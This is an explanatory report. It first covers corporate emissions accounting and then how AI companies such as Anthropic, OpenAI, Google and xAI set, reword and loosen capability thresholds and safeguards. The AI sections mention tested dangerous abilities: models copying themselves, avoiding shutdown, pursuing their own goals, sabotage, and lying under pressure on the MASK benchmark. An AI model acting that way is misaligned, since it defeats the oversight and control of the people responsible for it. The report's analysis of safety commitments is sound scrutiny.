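Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard published by the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business association. The Protocol sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what the company emits directly, for example from its boilers and lorries. Scope 2 covers what others emit to make the electricity, heat, steam and cooling that it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the products. Scope 3 made up 85 per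 cent of the 18.8 million tonnes in the 2025 inventory of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*.

Emissions from the same activity can move from one scope to another. Amazon reported 15.4 million tonnes of scope 1 emissions for 2025, nearly all from burning fuel, much of it in its own vans, trucks and planes. If it hired another firm to make the same deliveries, the emissions from those deliveries would become scope 3. A company that had pledged to cut only scopes 1 and 2 could report this shift as progress.

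### Two figures for the same electricity

Since 2015 the GHG Protocol has asked companies to calculate their scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method multiplies a company's electricity use by the average emissions rate of the grids where it operates, while the market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy (GHG Protocol, *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary*, 2026).

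Suppose a firm uses 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a year on a grid that emits 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide per GWh. Its grid-based figure is 40,000 tonnes. A wind farm receives one energy certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, and it can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. If the firm buys 100,000 certificates, one for each megawatt-hour it uses, its contract-based figure falls to zero. It can then advertise that it runs on 100 per cent renewable electricity, though the same power stations supply it and burn as much coal and gas as before.

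Whether the purchase cut any emissions depends on what it changed at the wind farm. If each certificate costs $3 and the farm sells its electricity for $50 a megawatt-hour, the firm has spent $300,000 and raised the farm's income by 6 per cent. A farm that already exists would have run without the money, much like the Chinese wind farms that sold carbon credits. The firm could instead sign a power purchase agreement, promising to buy the output of an unbuilt wind farm for 15 years, which the developer could use to borrow the money to build it. The case for additionality is much stronger with this agreement, but the contract-based figure is zero either way.

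Certificates can also leave some emissions out of everyone's accounts. Suppose the firm's grid supplies 1,000 GWh and emits 400,000 tonnes. The firm claims 100 GWh of wind power and reports zero. If the other customers use the grid average for their 900 GWh, they report 360,000 tonnes, and nobody reports the remaining 40,000. To prevent this, the other customers should use the "residual mix", which leaves out the wind power that the firm has claimed. This raises their average from 400 to 444 tonnes per GWh and brings the total back to 400,000. But Ernst & Young's report for Alphabet notes that comprehensive residual figures exist only for Europe, so double counting is possible elsewhere.

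*Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022), by Anders Bjørn and colleagues, examined 115 companies whose targets had been approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, a partnership that checks corporate climate goals. The companies reported that their combined scope 2 emissions fell by about 31 per cent between 2015 and 2019. Without renewable energy certificates, the fall was about 10 per cent, which is why the University of Edinburgh's *Firms inflate green energy claims, study finds* describes reported reductions as up to three times too high. Bloomberg's *Companies' Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits* reported that if companies kept buying certificates at the same rate, 42 per cent of the scope 2 cuts they had pledged would not be real.

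These estimates assume that certificates have no effect on how much renewable power gets built. Earlier research supports this, but the assumption is probably a little too harsh, since certificate income must help some projects. *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (2025) tested a sample of companies against stricter certificate rules and found that up to half would have fallen behind their targets, but a few that had replaced doubtful certificates with better ones would have done better than they reported.

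### Technology companies under both methods

The gap between the two methods is widest at companies that buy a lot of electricity and many contracts, such as the large data-centre operators. The table gives their scope 2 emissions, from Ernst & Young's report for Alphabet, its *Independent Accountants' Review Report* for Amazon and Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). Meta's figures come from Meta (2025) and are for the year before its newest report. The figures cover all the electricity each company buys, including for Amazon's warehouses and shops.

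| Company and period | Grid-based (million tonnes) | Contract-based (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | 21.82 | 3.74 |
| Google (Alphabet), 2025 | 15.15 | 2.82 |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 12.03 | 2.71 |
| Microsoft, year to June 2024 | 9.96 | 0.26 |
| Meta, 2024 | 5.97 | 0.001 |

Meta's contract-based figure for 2024 was 1,358 tonnes, less than a four-thousandth of its grid-based figure. Its newest report, published in November 2026, covers 2025. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports that the company's emissions across all three scopes were 11.9 million tonnes by the contract-based method and 21.7 million by the grid-based one. Its electricity use had grown by 35 per cent in a year.

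A company's contract-based figure can depend heavily on cheap certificates, as Microsoft's did. Between its 2020 and 2024 financial years, Microsoft's contract-based scope 2 emissions fell by 43 per cent while its grid-based emissions more than doubled. In February 2025 it stopped using certificates bought separately from electricity under short-term agreements. Its contract-based emissions then rose more than tenfold in a year, while its grid-based emissions rose by 21 per cent.

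Microsoft explains in its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) that it would rather pay for projects that bring new power to the grid, and accepts that its reported emissions will be higher in the near term. If it cared only about its published total, it would have kept buying the certificates, which were cheap. This is good evidence that companies don't always choose the method that makes their emissions look lowest.

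Microsoft still reported that it had matched 100 per cent of its electricity with renewable energy. Its contracts and own generation covered 34.5 of the 37.0 million megawatt-hours it used, or 93 per cent. It reached 100 by also counting the renewable power already in its ordinary grid supply. Google's 100 per cent also includes grid renewables and is a worldwide total. In North America, Google's contracts reduced its scope 2 emissions from 11.7 million tonnes to 0.8 million. In the Asia-Pacific region, the reduction was only from 2.2 million to 1.9 million. A company can reach 100 per cent globally by buying surplus renewable power in one region, without covering a data centre in another.

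Amazon reports that it matched all its electricity use with renewable energy in 2025 for the third year running. In 2019 it promised to use 100 per cent renewable energy by 2030, so on its own reading it kept the promise seven years early. Cruz (2026), in *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises*, calculated from the company's data that its total emissions rose by 58 per cent over the same period. Some of that growth came from activities unrelated to electricity. But a customer who read the 2019 promise probably pictured servers running on renewable power, while Amazon's claim is that the renewable energy it buys over a year matches the electricity it uses that year.

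Computer Weekly reported that the Kairos Fellowship, a campaign group, accused Google of using purchases of carbon-free energy generated elsewhere to hide its real data-centre emissions. "Hide" is too strong, because Google publishes its emissions both with and without those purchases, although its targets use the lower figure. But the grid-based figure, which leaves the purchases out, gives a company almost no credit for paying for a wind farm that would not otherwise exist, because one wind farm barely changes the grid average. A company judged only on that figure would have little reason to buy clean power.

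### Matching by the year or by the hour

The Protocol's managers have been revising the electricity rules since 2022. Under the present rules, a firm can cover electricity used at midnight in January with certificates from solar panels at noon in June. An expert group of about 45 people proposed that large companies match their certificates to their consumption hour by hour. The certificates would also have to come from generators that could plausibly deliver power to where the company uses it.

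Suppose the firm with 100 GWh uses electricity at a constant rate day and night, and buys certificates for 100 GWh of solar power, all generated during the half of the year's hours that have daylight. With annual matching, it reports zero emissions. With hourly matching, the certificates cover only the 50 GWh it used in daylight, and the other 50 GWh would add 20,000 tonnes at the grid average. The figure would often be higher still under the proposal, because the firm would have to use the residual mix or a fossil-fuel rate for any electricity its certificates did not cover.

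Google has pursued hourly matching since 2020, when it set a target of running on carbon-free energy "24/7" by 2030. According to Cruz, it reached about 65 per cent on an hourly basis in 2025, a percentage point lower than the year before, while claiming 100 per cent on an annual basis. In 2025 it also began using certificates that record the hour of generation, though Trellis, a trade publication, reports that the supply is limited. Supporters argue that hourly rules would direct money to batteries and to power sources that run at night, which a grid full of solar panels needs most. A modelling study from Princeton University (Xu, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) found that annual matching did little to lower a grid's long-run emissions and that hourly matching could do much more, at a higher cost.

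Apple, Amazon, the equipment maker Schneider Electric and other companies have warned that tougher rules would slow companies' move to clean energy. They fear that hourly matching would cost so much that many buyers would give up. Amazon and Meta also belong to the Emissions First Partnership, a group that wants companies to count the emissions their purchases avoid, wherever and whenever that happens. A solar farm displaces more carbon dioxide on a grid that runs mostly on coal than on one that is already clean, so it makes sense to build there first. But a company would have to estimate what the grid would have emitted without its solar farm, and that estimate could go wrong in the same ways as the forest baselines.

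Each side's position suits its own purchases. Google has spent years preparing for hourly accounting, whereas Amazon's and Meta's claims of 100 per cent rest on annual totals and would shrink under it. The warning about cost deserves more weight for power purchase agreements than for cheap certificates, because developers might build fewer wind farms if fewer companies signed the agreements, while a drop in purchases of certificates from old wind farms would change little. The proposal would partly address this concern by letting companies keep counting their existing long-term contracts. But it would not guarantee new supply, since a company could match its use every hour with certificates from a nuclear station that has run for forty years. Some who replied to the consultation therefore wanted claims limited to newer projects.

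The consultation closed in January 2026 with nearly 1,100 responses. Trellis reported that only 22 per cent strongly favoured hourly matching. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62 per cent of the responses, and support was lowest among companies and industry groups, so the result mainly reflects the views of those who would have to follow the rule. Campaign groups and academics were divided. Respondents broadly supported exempting most organisations from hourly matching but disagreed about whether the proposed concessions went far enough.

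In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board asked the expert group to work on several contract-based approaches instead of settling on one. A second consultation was due later in the year and the final standard in 2027, according to Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026). Meanwhile, the Science Based Targets initiative's new requirements will oblige large electricity users to publish how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour, as Wright (2026) reported in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*. A company could still claim 100 per cent renewable electricity for the year, but readers would also see the hourly figure.

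### Supply chains, base years and sold assets

Scope 3 gives companies the most room to choose, because they must estimate most of it from their spending and it includes a lot they could leave out. In 2025, Google introduced a new total for tracking its climate goal. That year's total was 14.5 million tonnes, about 4.4 million less than its full inventory under the Protocol. ESG Dive reports that Google left out some food purchasing and some goods and services that it considers peripheral to its main business or hard to influence.

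Leaving suppliers' emissions out of a company's total does not reduce them. It has not made Google's record look much better either. Google reports that its smaller total has risen 81 per cent since 2019, and Cruz calculates that the full total rose 82 per cent. Google also still publishes the full inventory. The exclusion could matter later, because a company that leaves out its hardest-to-cut emissions can reach a net-zero goal while they continue.

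A company's base year serves as its baseline, and a high one makes later years look better. Meta announced its net-zero goal in 2020 but promised to hold its scope 3 emissions in 2030 to their 2021 level. By Cruz's figures, Meta's total emissions in 2024 were 60 per cent above 2020 but only 41 per cent above 2021. Meta may have had a legitimate reason to choose 2021, since offices and travel shut down in 2020 and a pandemic year is a poor guide to normal business. Even measured from 2021, its scope 3 emissions had more than doubled by 2025, and the company has said openly that it is reconsidering its 2030 timeline.

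A company can also change which comparison it highlights. Microsoft's 2024 and 2025 reports stated in the text how far emissions had risen since 2020. Cruz found that the 2026 report gives the 25 per cent rise over the previous year but not the 58 per cent rise since 2020, which readers can still calculate from the fact sheet.

Selling a polluting asset takes its emissions off the seller's books without stopping them. In 2021 Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni, which all had climate pledges, sold their stakes in the Umuechem oil field in Nigeria. Satellite records in *Transferred Emissions* (2022), by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, show that the field had not routinely flared gas in the years before the sale and that flaring surged afterwards. The group also found that in oil and gas deals between 2017 and 2021, assets moved from companies with net-zero pledges to companies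 without them more than twice as often as the other way round.

The Protocol has a rule against claiming such sales as reductions. Suppose a company emits 100 tonnes in its base year and later sells a plant that emits 30. Its emissions appear to fall by 30 per cent. Under the Protocol, the company must also take the plant out of its base year, which becomes 70, so its reduction is zero. Companies that write their own targets need not follow this rule. Not every sale is an evasion, since climate-minded investors have pressed oil companies to get rid of their dirtiest assets, and a buyer may run a field better than the seller did. But the seller can't take credit for a reduction unless the new owner emits less.

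### "Carbon neutral" and the law

Companies that could not bring their counted emissions to zero often claimed to be carbon neutral, meaning that they had bought enough credits to cover what remained. For a single product, this could cost very little. If making and delivering a shirt emits 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide, a shop can call it carbon neutral by buying one hundredth of a credit, which costs 5 cents at $5 a credit.

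*Demand for low-quality offsets by major companies undermines climate integrity of the voluntary carbon market* (2024), by Gregory Trencher and colleagues, covers the 20 companies that used the most credits between 2020 and 2023. The researchers judged that 87 per cent of those credits carried a high risk of not representing real, additional reductions. Most came from forest protection and renewable energy projects, and the companies tended to buy cheap ones. The researchers assessed risk and did not measure what each project achieved, but their finding fits the evidence on forest credits and Chinese wind farms. It suggests that buyers did not pay for quality even when they could afford it.

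In *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies* (2025), Niklas Stolz and Benedict Probst tested the common suspicion that companies buy offsets to put off cutting their own emissions. They studied 89 multinationals in the oil and gas, car and airline industries and found no significant difference in climate efforts between companies that used offsets and those that did not. Most spent little on offsets compared with their investment budgets. The comparison can't show what a particular airline would have done without credits. But if companies without offsets were no quicker to cut emissions, offsets are unlikely to be the main reason that the others were slow. Poor credits made companies' claims of neutrality false, but did not necessarily increase their emissions.

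Some companies voluntarily stopped claiming to be carbon neutral, while others stopped only after being taken to court. Google described its operations as carbon neutral every year from 2007 to 2022, relying on renewable energy purchases and carbon credits, but stopped doing so from 2023.

In March 2024 the Amsterdam district court ruled that the airline KLM had misled customers with advertising that overstated the benefits of measures such as tree planting and alternative fuels. In June 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against the sweet maker Katjes, which had advertised in a trade newspaper that it made all its products in a climate-neutral way. Katjes had paid for climate projects through a consultancy, and the advertisement gave an address where readers could find the details. The court held that "climate neutral" could mean either cutting emissions or paying for offsets,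 that the two were not equivalent, and that advertisers had to explain in the advertisement itself which one they meant.

In August 2025, the regional court in Frankfurt ruled against Apple for advertising some of its watches as carbon neutral, a claim based partly on credits from eucalyptus plantations in Paraguay. The court objected because the leases on three-quarters of the plantation land would run out in 2029, with no guarantee of renewal, while it reasoned that buyers would expect the carbon to stay in the trees until about 2050.

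These rulings left companies free to use the words if they explained them well enough. An EU consumer protection directive, which has applied since 27 September 2026, goes further. It bans companies from using offsets to claim that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on the climate, regardless of the quality of the credits or the explanation. Such claims must be based on the product's own emissions. A shirt maker can no longer buy its hundredth of a credit and print "carbon neutral" on the label, but it can still advertise that it gives money to protect forests if it does so honestly.

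The ban covers products, including services such as flights. A claim that a whole company is carbon neutral instead comes under the EU's older, more general rules on misleading advertising, so a court would have to decide each case. Companies that want to keep the phrase therefore have a reason to move it from the label to the corporate website.

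## Where AI companies set and move capability thresholds

Unlike a carbon inventory, which covers emissions a company has already caused, AI companies' pledges concern harms that have mostly not happened yet, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a chatbot helped someone build. The companies therefore track what their models can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model would need stronger protection, and a company publishes its thresholds and protections in a safety framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023 and had issued nine versions of its own by July 2026.

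### If-then commitments

Most safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. This spares the company the cost of protections that its current models don't need, and lets it choose the threshold before it has a finished model and a launch date to protect.

Several steps lie between identifying a danger and triggering a safeguard. One danger in Anthropic's 2023 policy was a model that could copy itself to other computers, obtain money and avoid being shut down. To avoid testing that directly, the company planned to use simpler tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours each, and listed five as placeholders. A model that succeeded on half of the tasks would cross the threshold. In 2024 Anthropic's testers counted a task as passed if the model completed it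 at least once in ten attempts.

Each of these choices can change the result. A model with a one-in-ten chance of completing a task on any attempt passes 10 per cent of the time if given one attempt and 65 per cent of the time if given ten, so it could land on either side of the 50 per cent line. Results also depend on elicitation, meaning the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, for example by prompting it well or giving it tools.

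People then have to interpret the scores. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company runs automated tests on every covered model, with pass marks it has set in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results alongside other evidence and can ask for further research. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who make the final decision. A high score therefore does not trigger the safeguards by itself. This is reasonable because a test can be faulty, and OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what a model can do. But outsiders who know the score still can't tell whether OpenAI will apply the safeguards.

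### Anthropic's first review of itself

When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it also listed the ways it had fallen short in the first year. According to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder tasks without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed to show that the model was far enough below the threshold to leave a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed at most a minimal risk to safety.

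The company didn't have to publish that list, and the tobacco companies never volunteered anything like it. But the company also changed several of the rules it had broken. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the short deadline had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well. That reason is believable, but the change loosened the rule by much more than three days. The company also replaced the sixfold margin with an informal estimate, arguing that the science could not support a precise figure. This loosened the rule too, though a company gains little by promising a margin it can't measure.

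Passing the self-copying tasks also no longer triggered stronger safeguards, only more testing. Anthropic had come to believe that those abilities, at the level it first described, did not call for the stronger protections it named ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). If that was right, the change was an honest revision, but it removed the only numerical trigger.

Another change in the same revision made the policy stricter. Under the old rules, a model counted as below a threshold if it stayed below the pass mark on tests chosen in advance. From October 2024, Anthropic had to make a positive case that the model was far enough from the threshold, and could no longer treat it as safe by default if the evidence was unclear.

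### Splitting the research threshold

The 2024 revision also added a threshold for AI research, because a model that speeds up AI development could bring on every other danger sooner. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or by dramatically accelerating AI development. In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold into two, one for each ability, with different safeguards. It said the update clarified which thresholds required safeguards beyond ASL-3.

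The split loosened the rule for the lower level. Anthropic had said in 2024 that the combined threshold might call for security at the next level, ASL-4, or beyond. After the split, a model that could replace junior researchers needed only ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. A company can reasonably treat such a model as less alarming than runaway AI research. The same update tightened another part of the policy by adding a threshold for models that would substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

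Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, which would have required ASL-4 tests for its first ASL-3 model. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. Less than two months after the change, it released its first ASL-3 model. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records both promises, but the summary on the company's website mentions only the new one.

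### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had reached the threshold of significantly helping someone with a basic technical education to make a weapon of mass destruction. In one of its trials, though, people who drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model's help as with the internet alone. Anthropic had ruled out the threshold for every earlier model, but concluded that it could no longer do so and applied its ASL-3 protections as a precaution. These included filters that block dangerous answers about weapons and tighter security for the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

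A precautionary trigger like this removes much of a company's incentive to keep its tests weak. Without one, the company can keep releasing models as long as the results are inconclusive. Anthropic used filters that cost money to run and sometimes blocked harmless questions, though it could have interpreted the mixed results more generously. This is some of the best evidence that a voluntary threshold can constrain a company, even though Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security was meant to stop eight days before the launch.

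On 10 February 2026 Anthropic stated that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because it no longer wanted to rely only on those assessments, it had promised a few months earlier to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It now published one for Opus 4.6. Crossing the threshold would have required much the same analysis.

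Doubt led to extra work in both cases. The company treated Opus 4 as if it had crossed the threshold. It decided that Opus 4.6 had not, on evidence it admitted was partly subjective, but did part of the required work anyway. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low.

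### Rewording the thresholds in 2026

Two weeks after the statement on Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, and the entry-level threshold disappeared.

| Version | What crosses the AI research threshold | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatic acceleration | New threshold |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate levels | Looser safeguards for the lower level |
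| February 2026 | Dramatic acceleration, such as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | Much harder to cross |
| April 2026 | The same, measured by AI's overall abilities and not by researchers' productivity | Clearer, and harder to cross than on the other reading |
| July 2026 | Twice the pace expected without AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace seen without it | Clearer, and harder to cross |

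Anthropic kept the sabotage analysis that its old threshold would have triggered, although the February change on its own looks as if the company dropped a threshold it was about to cross. The new policy puts the analysis under a separate heading and applies it to any AI system with enough access and independence to do lasting damage, whether or not the system can replace a researcher. The larger retreat was in what Anthropic promised to do once a threshold was crossed, since it no longer committed to applying the strongest safeguards regardless of what its competitors did.

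In its April rewording, Anthropic specified that "doubling the rate of progress" meant AI itself improving twice as fast. The phrase could also have meant that researchers got twice as much done. The chosen meaning is more demanding, because progress also depends on computing power and other inputs, so researchers who do twice as much don't produce twice the progress. Anthropic described the change on its website as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes".

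Whether the July version's threshold is met depends on what counts as normal progress. Suppose the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research was 10 points a year on some scale of ability. This year other sources of progress are weakening, and the pace would be 6 without AI's help but is 14 with it. AI has more than doubled this year's pace, but the threshold would not be met until the pace reached 20, twice the old record. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to catch the start of self-reinforcing improvement, and that AI which merely offset a slowdown elsewhere might never lead to it. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

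That is a sound reason, but the wording took effect on 8 July 2026, and the company's next risk report assessed its models as of a week later. The report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR saw an unredacted copy and, according to Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, calculated that the report's private figures implied 1.97. A result that close to two can fall on either side depending on the baseline. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not see the unredacted material,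 read METR's findings in early November as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended share-offering filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, since the policy applies when the company will "observe or expect" the doubling. A company determined never to cross the threshold would be unlikely to include "expect" in the rule or rely on it. Anthropic may also have been more candid because companies selling shares can be sued for leaving out serious risks. But it did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and it was still working out what meeting the threshold implied.

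Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". The March 2025 version had covered models that substantially helped a moderately resourced state programme. The new version covers models that a well-funded team could use in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to carry out the whole job from design to use. A model that made a team with such a specialist work five times faster would apparently not count. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a reasonable main scenario but worried that the company would consider no others.

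The new wording is stricter in one respect. Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, so it can't argue that a new model adds little to what last year's model already offered. The dye works, by contrast, made its pledge easier to meet by choosing a year with a burst tank as its baseline.

Mowshowitz also expects AI companies to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it when the danger is obvious. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he objects that they do so too easily when a release is pending, and argues that a commitment means little unless a company will sometimes keep it to its own disadvantage, even after coming to think the rule is mistaken.

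### OpenAI's shorter list

When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it dropped persuasion as a tracked category. The first version, from 2023, had tracked it along with weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. The highest persuasion level in that version was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the update as a sharper focus on the most important risks. The framework now covers only severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that much of the problem needed a society-wide response. It would instead rely on its ban on political campaigning with its products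 and on monitoring for misuse after release.

Experts interviewed by Fortune disagreed about the change (Goldman and Kahn 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their models approached them. An anonymous safety researcher defended OpenAI, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon.

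Bogen's worry had some basis. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" overall because of persuasion alone, and medium was the highest rating at which its own rules allowed release. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* also challenged the idea that harm from persuasion can always be remedied, since people whom a machine has talked into something may not want to undo it. This is a good objection to leaving out the extreme case, but a weaker one for ordinary propaganda, which OpenAI can probably police better by watching accounts than by testing models. Overall the change loosened the framework, because OpenAI now has rules on how a persuasive model is used but no persuasion test that could stop its release.

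OpenAI also cut its four risk levels to two, "high" and "critical", explaining that "low" and "medium" had played no part in its decisions. Mowshowitz largely agreed, since every serious model would be at least medium, but regretted losing a scale that showed how close each model was to the next level. The old rule barred the release of any model rated above medium after safeguards. The new one allows the release of a "High" model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which Mowshowitz thought amounted to much the same thing. So the main effect of dropping the two levels was that the public lost some information.

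The new framework also set a High threshold for AI research, reached when a model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineering assistant would, relative to a 2024 baseline. Mowshowitz pointed out that with a 2021 baseline, the company would already have been close to the threshold. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document again before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting it in the weeks before GPT-6 Astra became its first model rated Critical.

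### What counts as a release

A threshold matters only for models that the company tests, and many promises take effect only when it releases a model. In July 2023 Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish safety reports for all significant new public releases. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 under the label "experimental". Within days anyone could use it for free. Google published the model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks after the launch, and critics said it lacked detail. Google said that an experimental release is a way to gather feedback before general availability, and that it had tested the model for safety before releasing it.

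If so, the public was probably in no greater danger than if the model card had been on time. But outsiders could not examine the tests while millions of people were starting to use the model. Calling the model "experimental" did not change what it could do or who could use it. In August 2025 some 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments, an accusation the company denied. The following month Google revised its safety framework to extend its reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its AI research thresholds.

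OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a "frontier" model. The company's framework also exempts most models fine-tuned or distilled (adapted or compressed) from one already below the High threshold. Goldman and Kahn reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. Retesting every small variant would waste effort, but many small changes could, in principle, add up to a large one without a full test.

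A model can also be dangerous before release. Anthropic's policy therefore covers internal models that the company uses for large-scale autonomous research, and in its August 2026 report the company assessed one that it did not plan to release. A rule triggered only by public launch would not have applied to that model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. Making the model available to third parties counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This exception makes sense for a few hired testers, but a company could try to claim it for a public "experiment". That would be difficult to argue for a model with millions of users.

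### A target that is easy to pass

Elon Musk's company xAI avoided some of these ambiguities in its August 2025 framework by setting numerical thresholds. To limit the risk of losing control of a model, it promised to release only models with a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public benchmark. Each test starts with a neutral question to establish what the model treats as true. The model is then put under pressure to state something else, for instance by having it play a publicist for a company with something to hide. The benchmark counts how often the model contradicts its own answer.

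Anyone with access to the model can run the test, so the result doesn't depend on a committee's judgement. But a model can lie under pressure in 49 cases out of 100 and still pass. The benchmark's first results, published earlier in 2025, showed several leading models already doing better than that. xAI reported 43 per cent for Grok 4 in the same month as the framework, so the model it had on sale already met the target. The framework set a stricter limit on dangerous help with weapons or crime, allowing models to answer fewer than one in 20 such requests.

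The honesty target is also a loose proxy for the danger. A model that lies when a user tells it to play a dishonest publicist is following instructions, while the models that worry researchers most would deceive people without being asked. A company might pass the test simply by training its model to refuse such roles. A target of one in two could still be a starting point if xAI lowered it as models improved, but a company that keeps the target at that level can report full compliance without becoming any safer.

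### Counting computation instead

Legislators can avoid arguments about a model's abilities by counting the arithmetic operations used to train it. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. This measure is attractive because a developer knows the figure roughly before training starts, it requires no dangerous experiments, and for years more computation has reliably produced more capable models.

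But computation is a proxy for ability, and the relation between them changes as methods improve. To explain its own threshold, Anthropic uses an example in which a year of normal progress triples the efficiency of training. If that rate held, developers could reach the ability of a 10²⁶ model with less computation each year:

| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 10²⁵ |
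| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 0.4 × 10²⁵ |

After one year the model would fall outside California's definition, and after three it would be below the European threshold too, though it could do everything the original could. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a model use more computation to reason when it answers a question, which does not count as training. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that reasoning methods could unlock new abilities without as much training as before. Developers could do all of this without intending to evade the law.

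A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies will train models that exceed 10²⁵ operations but are ordinary for their time, and they will have to do paperwork for little benefit. Lawmakers anticipated some of the problems with a fixed threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend updates.

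## What counts as an adequate AI safeguard

A company can leave a capability threshold unchanged and still change what happens when a model crosses it. Suppose a bank promises to keep any deposit above a million pounds in a vault that can withstand thieves. It could keep the million-pound limit but decide that "thieves" no longer includes its own staff. Every large deposit would still go into the vault, as promised, but the vault would have to keep out fewer people.

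AI companies' safeguard standards mostly cover two kinds of protection. Deployment safeguards, such as filters that block answers about weapons, limit what customers can get from a model the company runs. Security measures protect the model's weights from theft. Poor security can make even strong filters ineffective, because anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the company's filters don't apply.

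Both kinds of safeguard are expensive, and a company has to pay for them when a model crosses a threshold, usually shortly before it hopes to release the model. Critics have accused Anthropic and OpenAI of lowering their standards, or interpreting them loosely, at that point.

### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its ASL-3 protections, on 22 May 2025. Eight days earlier it had published version 2.2 of its policy, which amended a footnote on which attackers ASL-3 security did not have to stop. Anthropic called this a "minor revision".

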